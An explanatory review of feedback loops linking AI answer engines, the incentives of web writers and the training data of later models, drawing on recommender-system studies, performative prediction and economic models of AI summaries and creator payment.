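# Feedback loops between AI answers, what gets written on the web, and training data

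## How attention, writing and training data are connected

An answer engine replies to a question with text from a language model, usually based on web pages that the engine looks up at that moment. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Google runs AI Overviews, which shows summaries on its ordinary results page, and AI Mode, a conversational interface whose replies take the place of that page. ChatGPT search and Perplexity are similar services.

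People who write for the web have long depended on search engines for readers. Answer engines use their pages too, but the person asking may never visit them. If that changes what people bother to write, it also changes the material available to later answer engines. The result would be a feedback loop with four links:

1. Answers redirect attention, toward some pages and away from others.
2. Attention changes the reward for writing.
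3. Rewards change what people write, and what they have machines write.
4. The new pages return to AI systems, either through retrieval (finding pages at the moment of a query) or through the training of later models.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Google's summaries and Wikipedia, calls this a "potential feedback loop". "Potential" is accurate because each effect could be real but too weak to cause the next.

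### The older exchange

Search engines build their indexes from pages copied by crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that web publishers tolerated and even encouraged this copying because search engines sent them visitors. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) describes an implicit contract in which publishers gave access to their content in exchange for traffic.

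An organic click takes a searcher from the results page to an outside website that has not paid for its place. Referral traffic is the visits a website receives through links on another service, such as a search engine. A zero-click search ends without an organic click. The searcher may have found the answer on the results page, given up, or clicked an advertisement, so not every zero-click search is a visit lost by a publisher. Zero-click searches existed before AI answers. Google began placing panels of facts beside its results in 2012, and within two years search engines were quoting passages from web pages above the links.

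Visits support writing in several ways. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* lists advertising, new subscriptions, sales leads and commerce as ways commercial sites make money from visits. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising or subscriptions, but it needs readers because some become editors or donors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer of both, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Authors who earn nothing from their writing may still want to know that people read it.

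Regulators have started to protect this exchange. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed binding rules on Google's use of publishers' pages in generative AI. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) is expected to let publishers keep the traffic they need to make money from their content. The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, including a hobbyist with a blog.

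### How an answer engine works

Google's guide for website owners describes how AI Overviews and AI Mode answer a query. The language model first turns the query into several related ones, a step Google calls query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the extra queries might be about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds. Google then uses its ordinary search systems and index to retrieve pages for these queries. A ranker orders the retrieved pages and largely determines which ones the model receives. The model writes a reply from those pages, and the interface shows citations, which are links to pages that support the reply.

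An AI Overview is therefore closer to a summary of search results than to a chatbot answer generated from training data alone. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also draws this distinction. This matters for the feedback loop because a page can change an answer without anyone retraining the model. The page only has to be in the index, eligible to appear in search with a short extract, and on a site that Google's settings include in its AI features.

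Other companies run their own crawlers, many of which have a single purpose. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which gathers training data, and a Perplexity crawler that fetches particular pages when a user's session requires them. OpenAI documents the split most clearly. Its OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers, while GPTBot collects pages that may go into training. A site owner can allow one and refuse the other in robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should avoid. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both search and training.

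Retrieval is fast. OpenAI says that its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt. A prank by the BBC journalist Germain gives a rough idea of the speed for new pages. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how Germain published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself on top. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not, as Futurism reported. This was about as easy a case as retrieval can offer, because no other pages covered the subject. A new page on a subject that many pages already cover may take much longer to appear in answers, or may never appear.

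### How web pages become training data

Training, the slow route, begins with a bulk copy of the web. The best-known public copy comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that releases a new archive most months. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes an archive crawled from 7 to 20 August and released on 24 August. The archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, and 0.7 billion of the page addresses had not appeared in earlier archives. A page written in July could therefore be in a public archive by the end of August.

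Text takes far longer to get from the archive into a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the process for an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers started with 104 Common Crawl archives, the latest from the end of 2024, and cut them down in stages.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 archives | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language (English only) | 38.8 billion |
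| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 was kept. That ratio overstates how strict the filters were, because the archives hold many captures of the same page. After duplicates were removed, 9.7 billion documents remained, and roughly a third of those entered the mix. They supplied 76% of its tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

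Two details of the procedure are relevant to the feedback loop. When several documents were nearly identical, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a copy crawled later from another site could replace the original. A thorough rewrite would probably count as a separate document. The developers also scored pages for quality with a classifier, a program trained on examples of good and bad text. The good examples included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, so the scoring could favor pages that read like chatbot output, whether or not a chatbot wrote them.

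A fair estimate is that new web text takes months to years to reach a model through training, compared with hours to days through retrieval. When the *Olmo 3* paper appeared in December 2025, its newest web pages were almost a year old, and its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023. *CuraWeb* (2026), a training dataset from July 2026, also stops at Common Crawl's 2024 archives. Both are open projects. Some commercial developers may move faster, but Sadeddine and colleagues note that such developers do not usually share full details of their training data.

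The routes also differ in how easily a mistake can be corrected. If an author corrects a page, an answer engine can pick up the correction at the next crawl. A model that has learned the old version keeps it until someone trains the model further or replaces it, although retrieval may keep the error out of its answers in the meantime. The CMA now requires Google to offer publishers controls over whether pages it crawls for search are used for training, including fine-tuning (later adjustment of a model), and for "grounding" (basing an answer on retrieved pages).

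### One travel guide, four links

Suppose a woman who lives at the port of a small island writes a guide to the island. Each year she walks the paths again, checks the ferry times and corrects the page. The guide earns £1,800 a year from advertisements and commissions on ferry bookings, and the checking costs her £1,000 in fares and days off work.

A traveller asks an answer engine how to spend two days on the island without a car. The engine retrieves the guide and replies with the right pier, the morning ferry and the coastal path, citing her page. The traveller has what he needs and closes the window without opening her page, which makes this a zero-click search. His attention has gone to the answer instead of the guide, even though the information came from the guide.

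Now suppose that she loses half her visits this way and her income falls in proportion, to £900. That is no longer enough to cover the checking, so next spring she stays at home. Meanwhile, somebody else uses a language model to produce guides to 200 islands in an afternoon by rewriting whatever is already online, including last year's ferry times. Each page costs almost nothing to produce, so it can make a profit from very few visits. Both people have responded sensibly to their incentives, and the web has lost one checked guide and gained 200 unchecked ones.

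That autumn the ferry company moves to a different pier. Within days, a model with search can retrieve the rewritten page and send people to the old pier. A year or two later, the same page may be in a training set, and a model without search may give the old pier from memory. If that model's output is used in more guides, and those guides end up in more training sets, the error could contribute to what researchers call model collapse, the loss of accuracy and rare content that can build up when models train on earlier models' output.

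The travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell 90% following the arrival of AI Overviews, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. This resembles the first half of the loop, and the timing fits, but one closure is not enough to separate the effect of the summaries from other possible causes. Showing the rest of the loop would require finding out what replaced the blog on the web and whether later AI answers drew on it.

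### Loops that amplify and loops that dampen

A feedback loop need not be a spiral. What matters is the size and direction of the push that comes back. Suppose that 100 authors of first-hand guides stop checking their facts, and that the effects, after one trip through all four links, lead *g* × 100 more authors to stop. Those lead *g*² × 100 more, and so on. If *g* lies between −1 and 1, the total settles at

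100 / (1 − *g*).

With *g* = 0.5, the total is 200, so the loop amplifies the original change and then settles. With *g* = −0.5, some authors come back and the total is about 67, so the loop dampens the change. At *g* = 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something outside the sum intervenes.

In the island example, *g* could take either sign. It is positive if low-effort rewrites take more of the remaining attention and push out the next careful author. It is negative if travellers who were sent to the wrong pier start clicking through to sources again, or if the last good guide becomes more valuable because it has no competitors. Google's advice to website owners favours a negative *g*. Google asks for first-hand, "non-commodity" pages, and it treats pages made for every possible variation of a query, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses, as spam. If its rankers work as advertised,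 scarce first-hand knowledge should become easier to find. But a prominent citation doesn't by itself pay for an author's trip to the island, so the dampening works only if the citation brings visits or the answer engine pays for the page in some other way. Licensing deals do exist, and Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, but they doubt that such deals can reach small publishers.

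*g* also does not have to stay constant. In Peyronnet's theoretical model, the outcome depends on the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. If that share is below a threshold, the stock of usable web content shrinks and then holds steady, but if it is above the threshold, new writing cannot replace content as fast as it goes out of date, and the stock shrinks toward zero. The result follows from assumed equations and does not show which side of the threshold the real web is on.

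### What would show that the loop has closed

The loop is closed when a change in AI answers alters what people write, and that writing then changes later AI answers. Evidence for each step from a different place does not establish this, because a fall in clicks on one site, a rise in AI-generated text on another and a bad citation on a third could all have separate causes. The most likely confounder is the language model, which made text easier to produce at about the same time as it made AI answers possible. AI-generated pages would have multiplied even if every search engine had kept its old list of links. Germain's prank shows a page reaching AI answers through retrieval, but he wrote it to test chatbots, not in response to a change in his readership.

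Convincing evidence would trace one change through every stage of the feedback loop. Suppose Google introduced AI Overviews for island travel in one country but, for reasons unrelated to travel writing, withheld them in a similar one. Researchers would look for a fall in visits to travel guides in the first country, then for a change in the guides themselves that did not occur in the second. They would then have to find the changed pages among the material used for later AI answers.

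For retrieval, the last step is manageable. Researchers can remove the changed pages from what the engine retrieves, ask the same questions again and compare the replies. For training, they would need to compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on the changed pages, with search switched off for both. Outsiders could try this with a small open model, but only the companies that train the models behind the big answer engines have the data to do it for those models.

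## Earlier evidence from recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or posts each user of a platform sees. Recommenders were redirecting attention long before answer engines existed, and researchers have studied two feedback loops around them. In the first, the system learns from clicks that its own earlier recommendations caused. In the second, creators change their work to suit the system. The classic results on the first loop come from simulations published in 2017 and 2019. Research on the second includes a body of game theory and, more recently, a few field studies.

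### Learning from clicks that the system caused

Suppose a platform puts a video at the top of everyone's list and many people watch it. When the platform next trains its recommender, those views count as evidence that people like the video, although some people watched it only because it was at the top.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in every round. Each user weighed an item's appeal against its place in the list, and would choose the second item over the first only if it was about 1.7 times as appealing. Four of the recommenders were standard types, based on popularity, item attributes, social connections or patterns in past choices. A fifth ranked items at random, and a sixth used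 everyone's true tastes.

Chaney and colleagues tested each recommender under two training schedules. In one, it trained once after 50 rounds and then ran unchanged for 50 more. In the other, it retrained in each of 90 rounds on choices it had already influenced. They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, taking the overlap under the recommender that knew users' tastes as the ideal. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then fell back. Repeated training, which is routine for recommenders, pushed it above the ideal in every system except the random one, and the overlap kept growing without making users any better off. The users whose choices converged most tended to benefit least from them.

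*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models tastes that change, as real ones do. A user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user sees the item and ignores it. The paper calls interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In weak degeneracy, interest may come back between excursions, while in strong degeneracy it stays away.

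Their simulation compared five recommenders, each serving five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Interests degenerated fastest under a system that knew which items would move them most. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly and always served the top five was second fastest. Two algorithms that spent some of their recommendations on unfamiliar items were slower, and random choice was the slowest. Interests therefore degenerated faster when the system knew more about the user. But the click rule guarantees that interests will degenerate eventually, so the simulation can only compare speeds and is not evidence that real people's interests behave this way.

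As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose a pool of items that keeps growing, at least in proportion to time, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them. This connects the first loop to the second, because new items on the web have to be written by somebody, whereas a programmer can simply add them to a simulation. Chaney and colleagues noted that a shift in what people consume might eventually change what gets produced, but their simulation added ten new items per round regardless of consumption.

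### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write *θ* for a model's settings and D(*θ*) for the data that the world produces once that model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average error on its own data:

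PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from D(*θ*).

Here *Z* is one case, ℓ is the error on that case and E is the average. In ordinary machine learning, the data do not depend on *θ*. A model is performatively *optimal* if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively *stable* if no other model would do better on the data this model produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

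Perdomo and colleagues give an example with coin tosses that also works with clicks. Suppose 70% of the people who see a page would click on it, and each percentage point by which the predicted rate exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual rate, because the recommender displays the page more prominently. If the model predicts 70%, the actual rate is 74%. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and the actual rate rises to 74.8%. The process settles at the stable point of 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. This is the same kind of sum as 100 / (1 − *g*) in the previous section, with 0.2 in place of *g*.

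The optimal prediction is about 83%, even though the actual click rate would then be only 77%. Overstating the page's appeal raises its click rate, and a rate further from 50% is easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. "Optimal" here means only that the prediction minimizes this error, not that the page deserved the clicks.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable point if the error function is well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and the data do not react too sharply to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Later work has mostly weakened the case for accepting stability as the goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states that in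 general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. An answer engine could therefore reach a steady state with the web and still perform badly by its own measure of error.

The original framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is in use. This fits the web poorly, since an author who stopped writing because of AI answers may not come back when the search engine restores the old links.

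### Competing for exposure

Perdomo's framework doesn't specify what the people behind the data want. Game theorists assume that creators want exposure. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives a small example in which one provider can publish either of two items and a rival has only one. The numbers measure how satisfied each user would be.

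| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider, item A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First provider, item B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Rival's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The recommender shows each user the item that suits them best. If the first provider publishes B, it wins only user 3, and total user satisfaction is 2.6. If it publishes A, it wins users 2 and 3, but total satisfaction falls to 2.0 because user 3 now gets something barely better than the rival's item. A provider that wants the most displays will therefore publish A, leaving users worse off overall even though the recommender ranks the items correctly at every step.

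Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that no recommender can meet three conditions at once: always showing something, treating providers fairly (in a sense that includes favoring the most satisfying item), and guaranteeing a stable outcome in which no provider wants to switch. Their solution sometimes shows nothing, and it sets each item's chance of display by its Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each member adds to a group's result. In the example, the first provider would then get 1.6 expected displays from B and only 0.7 from A, which gives it the right incentive. But if an empty slot counts as zero, the users' total is about 2.1, hardly better than before.

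Whether creators specialize or all make the same thing depends on the model. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) attribute the outcome to how widely the recommender spreads exposure. In their exposure game, an item's share of a user's attention is proportional to exp(match / *τ*), where *match* measures how well the item fits the user and *τ* is the temperature. If two items have matches of 0.9 and 0.6, the better match gets 95% of the exposure at *τ* = 0.1 and 57% at *τ* = 1.

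A high temperature can result from exploration, the practice of showing users items that the system is unsure about. Hron and colleagues found that this works against niche creators, though one might expect it to help them. At high temperatures, creators converge on the average user because perfectly matching a small group's tastes brings little extra exposure. At low temperatures, they target and defend niches, or keep changing position without settling. When the researchers ran the game on user tastes estimated from MovieLens (film ratings) and LastFM (music listening), creators had already bunched together at *τ* = 1.

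Quality is fixed in that game. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let creators choose it, at a cost equal to quality raised to the power *β*. With *β* = 3, doubling the quality costs eight times as much. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes point in directions separated by an angle *θ*, an outcome in which everyone makes the same genre exists only if

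*β* ≤ 2 / (1 − cos *θ*).

The threshold is 2 if the groups have nothing in common (90 degrees) and 4 at 60 degrees. So with *β* = 3, creators specialize in the first case but can all settle on one compromise genre in the second. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of creators. Their profits are zero when they all make the same genre and can be positive when they specialize.

These games assume that creators know the whole system and control exactly where their work is placed in it, which overestimates even professionals. They also mostly ignore how much creators produce, which newer models take into account. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) lets creators choose how often to publish, and finds that choosing how much to explore means trading users' short-term satisfaction against creators' long-term engagement. *Algorithmic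 Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) treats attention as a subsidy. A platform may show some viewers content that isn't worth their time because their attention supports better work that other viewers value more. An answer engine that saves everyone's time could remove such a subsidy without anyone deciding to.

### What creators did when rankings changed

Platforms routinely test changes on users, but effects on creators are harder to measure, so there is little field evidence of them. According to Hron and colleagues, the difficulty is that creators take time to adapt and that a platform cannot easily test different algorithms on two groups of creators without showing each group's work to only part of the audience.

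The most direct test of whether attention leads creators to produce more comes from Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*. In 2022 a large Asian short-video platform randomly chose some creators for a boost in its rankings. Among creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, the boosted group got 265.65% more exposure than the control group and made 5.87% more videos, with no loss of quality. Attention does increase production, but the effect is small relative to the added exposure.

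A second experiment on the same platform suggests why a company might neglect these creators anyway. When the platform excluded half of these creators' videos from some viewers' recommendations, those viewers spent 0.33% more time watching on average, although the most active of them spent less.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*. For eight days in January 2021, a video platform stopped recommending a small set of very popular creators to a random 10% of its users. These users watched 1.34% less than a control group and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their own videos did not become more popular, so extra exposure cannot explain the increase in uploads. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing many very popular creators in the feed discourages people from competing. A company that judged the change by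 watching time alone would have rejected it.

Neither experiment shows creators changing the *kind* of thing they make. The best evidence for that comes from Instagram's turn toward video in 2022. *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) studied this change using 23,283 posts by 20 French news outlets. After the announcement in May, likes and comments on video posts rose by about 57% relative to picture posts (the paper's figure of 45% is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale). The outlets' share of posts with video rose by about 5 percentage points, but most of that increase came in September or later, at least four months after the announcement and after Instagram had partly backed down in response to user protests.

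The engagement estimate uses picture posts, which did not get the promotion, as a comparison group, but the production estimate has no comparison group. Every outlet faced the same change at the same time, and newsrooms may have been moving to video anyway because of TikTok. The delay is plausible because video costs more to make and outlets had to learn whether it was profitable, but it also makes other causes harder to rule out.

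### When the system can replace the work

Some of this applies directly to answer engines. Writers can adapt to a language model's ranking as they did to a recommender's. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators rewriting their work for such a ranker, and the features the ranker rewarded drifted away from independently judged quality. Because authors take time to adapt, a few weeks of testing AI answers on searchers would also reveal little about what authors will publish next year.

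The reward for being chosen by a recommender does not carry over to answer engines. When a recommender picks a video, its creator gains a view. In the exposure games, the creators' shares of attention always add up to the same total, so any attention one creator loses goes to others. An answer engine can pick the island guide from the previous section as its best source and still send its author no readers, so all the guides can lose readers at once.

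In Jagadeesan and colleagues' simplest case, with *N* identical users, no creator will spend more than *N* on quality, so the highest quality on offer is *N* to the power 1/*β*. If AI answers replace half the visits and *β* = 2, that ceiling drops by 29%, even though the ranking has not changed.

The small response in Hu and colleagues' experiment is less reassuring than it looks, because the experiment measured what small creators do with extra attention, and probably few of them made a living from their videos. An author who loses the income that pays for her travel might react much more strongly, and none of these studies tested that kind of loss.

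The data loop also changes, because a recommender learns from clicks on other people's work, whereas a language model can learn from text that earlier models wrote. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a case between these two in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*. In their model, generative AI competes with human creators for the same audience, and its strength depends on how much those humans have produced. They proved that, under certain conditions, the contest has exactly one equilibrium, a point at which no human creator gains by changing effort. That rules out endless instability, but people may write far less at the equilibrium than they did before. The AI in this model learns only from human work, so its own output never returns as training data.

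## Economic models of writing when an AI summarizes the page

*Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models how creators would respond to a summary that takes attention from all of them at once. The model includes both halves of the feedback loop, because the summary draws readers away from the pages and its quality depends on how much work creators put into them.

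### Competing below a summary

A fixed number of creators each write one page for the same search query. Three quantities describe a creator's position:

- *p*, the position bias, is the chance that a searcher looks at a page in a given position. It is larger near the top.
- *x*, the effort, runs from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that someone who looks at the page clicks on it, so the model treats effort and attractiveness as the same thing.
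- *γg*(*x*) is the cost of that effort. It rises more and more steeply, and *γ* is larger for less able creators. (This *g* is a cost function and has nothing to do with the loop strength *g* used earlier.)

Each click earns one unit of revenue, so a creator's utility is

*x* · *p* − *γg*(*x*).

The search engine ranks pages by effort. The quality of its summary is *h*(*µ*), where *µ* is the creators' average effort. Raising *µ* always improves the summary, but the gains shrink as *µ* rises.

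If creators have equal costs, no fixed set of efforts is stable. Take two creators. If they tie, either can add slightly more effort and take the higher position for certain. If one is ahead, she must be earning more than her rival, because otherwise she would do better by dropping to just above the rival's effort, which would still keep her in the better position. The rival would then do better by overtaking her. Any equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies, which means that each creator draws her effort at random from a probability distribution and no other choice would earn her more on average. Wu and colleagues proved that there is exactly one such equilibrium and that all the creators use the same distribution. They suggest a more natural reading than literal random choice, in which large news outlets with similar costs put their effort into different topics, so their order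 changes from query to query.

### The click experiment

To get realistic values of *p*, Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to each complete 24 search tasks on a mock search engine whose results and summaries were based on Google's. Half of the queries were factual and half were open-ended. Each person did eight tasks with no summary, eight with a summary that had no citations, and eight with a summary that cited four pages.

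| | No summary | Summary, no citations | Summary, four citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of looking at the top result in the list | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Chance of looking at the tenth result | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Position biases added together | 4.66 | 3.10 | 3.82, including cited links |

The last row shows roughly how many results a person looks at per search. That number fell by 33% with the plain summary and by 18% with the cited one. Citations shifted attention from the ordinary list to the summary, where the first cited link had a 73% chance of being seen and the fourth had a 15% chance. Participants read the summary in 791 of the 800 tasks that had one.

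All participants used the three interfaces in the same order, starting with no summary and ending with citations. Tiredness could explain some of the first drop, but not why attention recovered in the final set of tasks. Participants were also told to click on suitable pages, which people searching at home don't have to do. These numbers are good enough to use as inputs to a model, but they are weak evidence about real search traffic.

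With these values, Wu and colleagues calculated the search engine's profit before and after creators adjust their effort, assuming the summary cites pages at random and pays nobody. A good enough summary could raise profit before creators adjusted, but afterward profit was below the no-summary level in every setting they tried, across seven cost curves and five versions of *h*.

"Profit" here means user satisfaction multiplied by a constant, so the model leaves out the extra advertising revenue a search engine could earn when people stay on its own page. The creators' costs and the form of *h* are also assumptions. According to Wu and colleagues, a search engine could easily estimate *h* for its own summaries, but estimating creators' costs would take large-scale data on creators, which the researchers did not have.

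The effect of lower effort depends heavily on the choice of *h*. Halving the average effort lowers the summary's quality by 13% in the version with the smallest drop, where quality is the fifth root of average effort, and by 50% in the version with the largest. In all five versions, the summary has zero quality if nobody makes any effort. Whether that is reasonable depends on the question. To take two of the experiment's queries, an AI can name the capital of Kenya from old pages indefinitely, but it can't give the submission deadline for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, unless someone has published it. The long-run loss is therefore plausible for questions that need new information and doubtful for those that old pages can answer.

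### An illustration with one author

The effect on effort is easier to see with a single author and no rivals. This is a simplified example, not a result from Wu and colleagues. Let the cost be *γx*², so the author's utility is *xp* − *γx*². She keeps improving the page until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

*x* = *p* / (2*γ*).

Her surplus, the revenue left after the cost of effort, is then *p*² / (4*γ*).

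Suppose a summary cuts *p* by 38%, slightly more than the drop in the experiment. Her effort also falls by 38%, and her surplus falls to 0.62² of its old value, a loss of about 62%. Clicks also fall by about 62%, because fewer people look at the page and those who do find it less worth opening. A short experiment that ended before she adjusted her effort would show only a 38% drop in clicks.

How much a writer cuts her effort depends on how steeply her costs rise with effort. If the cost were *γx*⁴, the same loss of attention would reduce her effort by only 15%. Wu and colleagues suggest that low exponents fit specialized subjects and high ones fit entertainment and daily life. If so, the same loss of attention would reduce effort most on specialist pages.

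Fixed costs can make authors quit rather than just do less. Without them, as in the example and the full model, an author can always do slightly less, so nobody quits. But the author of the island guide has to buy a ferry ticket before she can check anything. With *p* = 1 and *γ* = 1, the surplus drops from 0.25 to about 0.10, which would no longer cover a fixed cost of 0.15, so an author with that cost would stop writing.

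The example also assumes that clicks are her only reward. If half of her reward for effort came from something else, such as reputation or enjoyment, effort would fall by 19% instead of 38%. The lost visits may also be worth less than average. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, cite figures from Piano, a software company for publishers, in which search traffic fell by 36% in 2025 but revenue fell by 16%. Those figures can't isolate the effect of AI answers, but they suggest that income falls by a smaller percentage than search visits.

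### Citing pages or paying for them

Wu and colleagues consider two remedies, citations and payments. A citation restores some of a page's lost attention. A payment of *c* per unit of effort has the same mathematical effect, because it changes the author's utility to *x*(*p* + *c*) − *γg*(*x*). In the one-author example, setting *c* to 38% of the old *p* returns her effort to its original level. The search engine would then pay her 38% of what she used to earn from clicks.

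With several creators of equal ability, the best payment scheme usually offers the same rate at every rank except the last, which gets nothing. The search engine follows the same pattern with citations, adjusting each page's chance of being cited until the expected gain in attention is the same at every rank except the last. Creators then have a reason to stay out of last place, even if they are unlikely to come first. When only some creators are experts, it is usually better to offer them a higher rate.

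With both remedies, long-run profit improved in every setting and rose above the no-summary level in most. It tended to stay below that level when the search engine earned little from each satisfied user and so had little reason to pay creators.

This comparison favors the summary because only the search engine with a summary pays creators. Some of the gain may therefore come from subsidizing good pages, which a search engine with ordinary links could also do. Paying creators by effort would also be hard in practice. In the model, effort is the chance of attracting a click, and a misleading headline can raise that chance without any fact-checking.

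### When payment replaces readers

Payment can keep a creator in business even if she loses her readers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like the stock-photo site Shutterstock, which sells creators' work alongside AI-made work trained on it. The model has two creators, one of higher quality than the other. Each has a cost of staying on the platform, and a creator who leaves takes her training data with her. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for the AI's.

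If the platform doesn't pay for training data, the lower-quality creator has to cover her costs from sales. The platform wants to keep her data, so it holds down the price of creators' work until she sells just enough to stay. If it must share AI revenue with creators, that constraint disappears. It can raise the price of their work, send buyers to the AI and still keep the data. For one of the paper's examples, the formulas give these results:

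| | Without payment for data | With payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI-made work | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Higher-quality creator's share of sales | 35% | 7.5% |
| Lower-quality creator's share of sales | 5% | 0% |
| AI's share of sales | 60% | 92.5% |

The AI is equally good in both columns, so payment alone causes the change. The lower-quality creator sells nothing but earns about 15 times as much as before, and the higher-quality creator's income rises about two and a half times. Buyers are worse off because creators' work costs more and the AI's price equals the full value they get from its output.

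A search engine decides how prominently to link to web pages, though it doesn't set a price for them. An engine that had already paid for a publisher's pages might have less reason to send readers there. This is an extrapolation from a market where the platform sells the work itself, but the incentive is similar.

The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. This is realistic for retrieval, since a publisher can block a crawler, and for licences that need renewing. It is much less realistic for old training data, because copies of the web are already in public archives. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to the data would have less reason to protect creators' sales. Creators would then have fewer sales left to lose, so payment would destroy fewer of them.

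This model holds quality fixed, so it can't show whether a paid data supplier keeps making good new work. The supplier might not, since an equal split of AI revenue pays the same for careless work as for careful work. Chaimanowong (2026) warns in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that payment by volume could encourage creators to upload large amounts of AI-made content. The paper instead proposes tying payment to the value of each piece, which doesn't require detecting AI text.

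In Chaimanowong's model, people make the type of work they prefer, at a cost, while the AI tool is free but produces a random piece from its own range. A bonus for pieces that the AI rarely produces therefore goes mostly to people. The assumption of randomness is the weak point, because anyone can now ask a language model for an article on an obscure island, so a rare subject no longer identifies human work. Rare information might identify it, if the scheme had a way to check that someone had been to the island.

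### Original creators and conventional ones

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, ask which creators a market for training data would discourage most. In their model, one AI company buys content from many creators. Each piece equals the truth plus two errors. One error is specific to the creator and shrinks with effort. The other is shared, such as a fashion or a common prejudice, and affects some creators more than others. Original creators have almost none of this shared error. The island guide's author would count as original, since her mistakes are unrelated to those in other guides.

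For an original creator, each unit of effort *e* adds one unit to the AI's precision, however much content the company already has. If effort costs her *ce*²/2, the best level for society is *e* = 1/*c*. But to get effort *e*, the company has to pay her *ce* per unit, so its profit from her is *e* − *ce*², which is largest at *e* = 1/(2*c*), half the social optimum.

Conventional creators repeat one another's errors, so extra effort from them loses value quickly as the total grows, and the best level of effort for them is low. If the company cuts effort below that level, the next unit soon becomes valuable again, so the company cuts less. In a market of many identical conventional creators, effort settles at about 79% of the social optimum. Original creators' effort falls further short of its optimum, a difference Dai and colleagues call the originality penalty. The term doesn't imply that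 the company offers original creators a lower rate.

The shortfall comes from the power of a single buyer, so competition between AI companies should reduce it. The model leaves out readers. In the model, nobody writes anything if the AI company pays nothing. That conclusion is too strong, because people filled the web with text long before AI companies paid for it. The penalty is more relevant to people who produce data mainly for AI companies than to a blogger with an audience.

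The second half of the paper models changes over time and assumes that old data steadily loses value. As the AI improves, conventional creators rely on it more and their shared error grows. Their work becomes less useful to the company, so it lowers the single price it pays all creators, and original creators may leave. If they all left, the AI's precision could not rise above a certain limit, no matter how much conventional text the company bought. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision".

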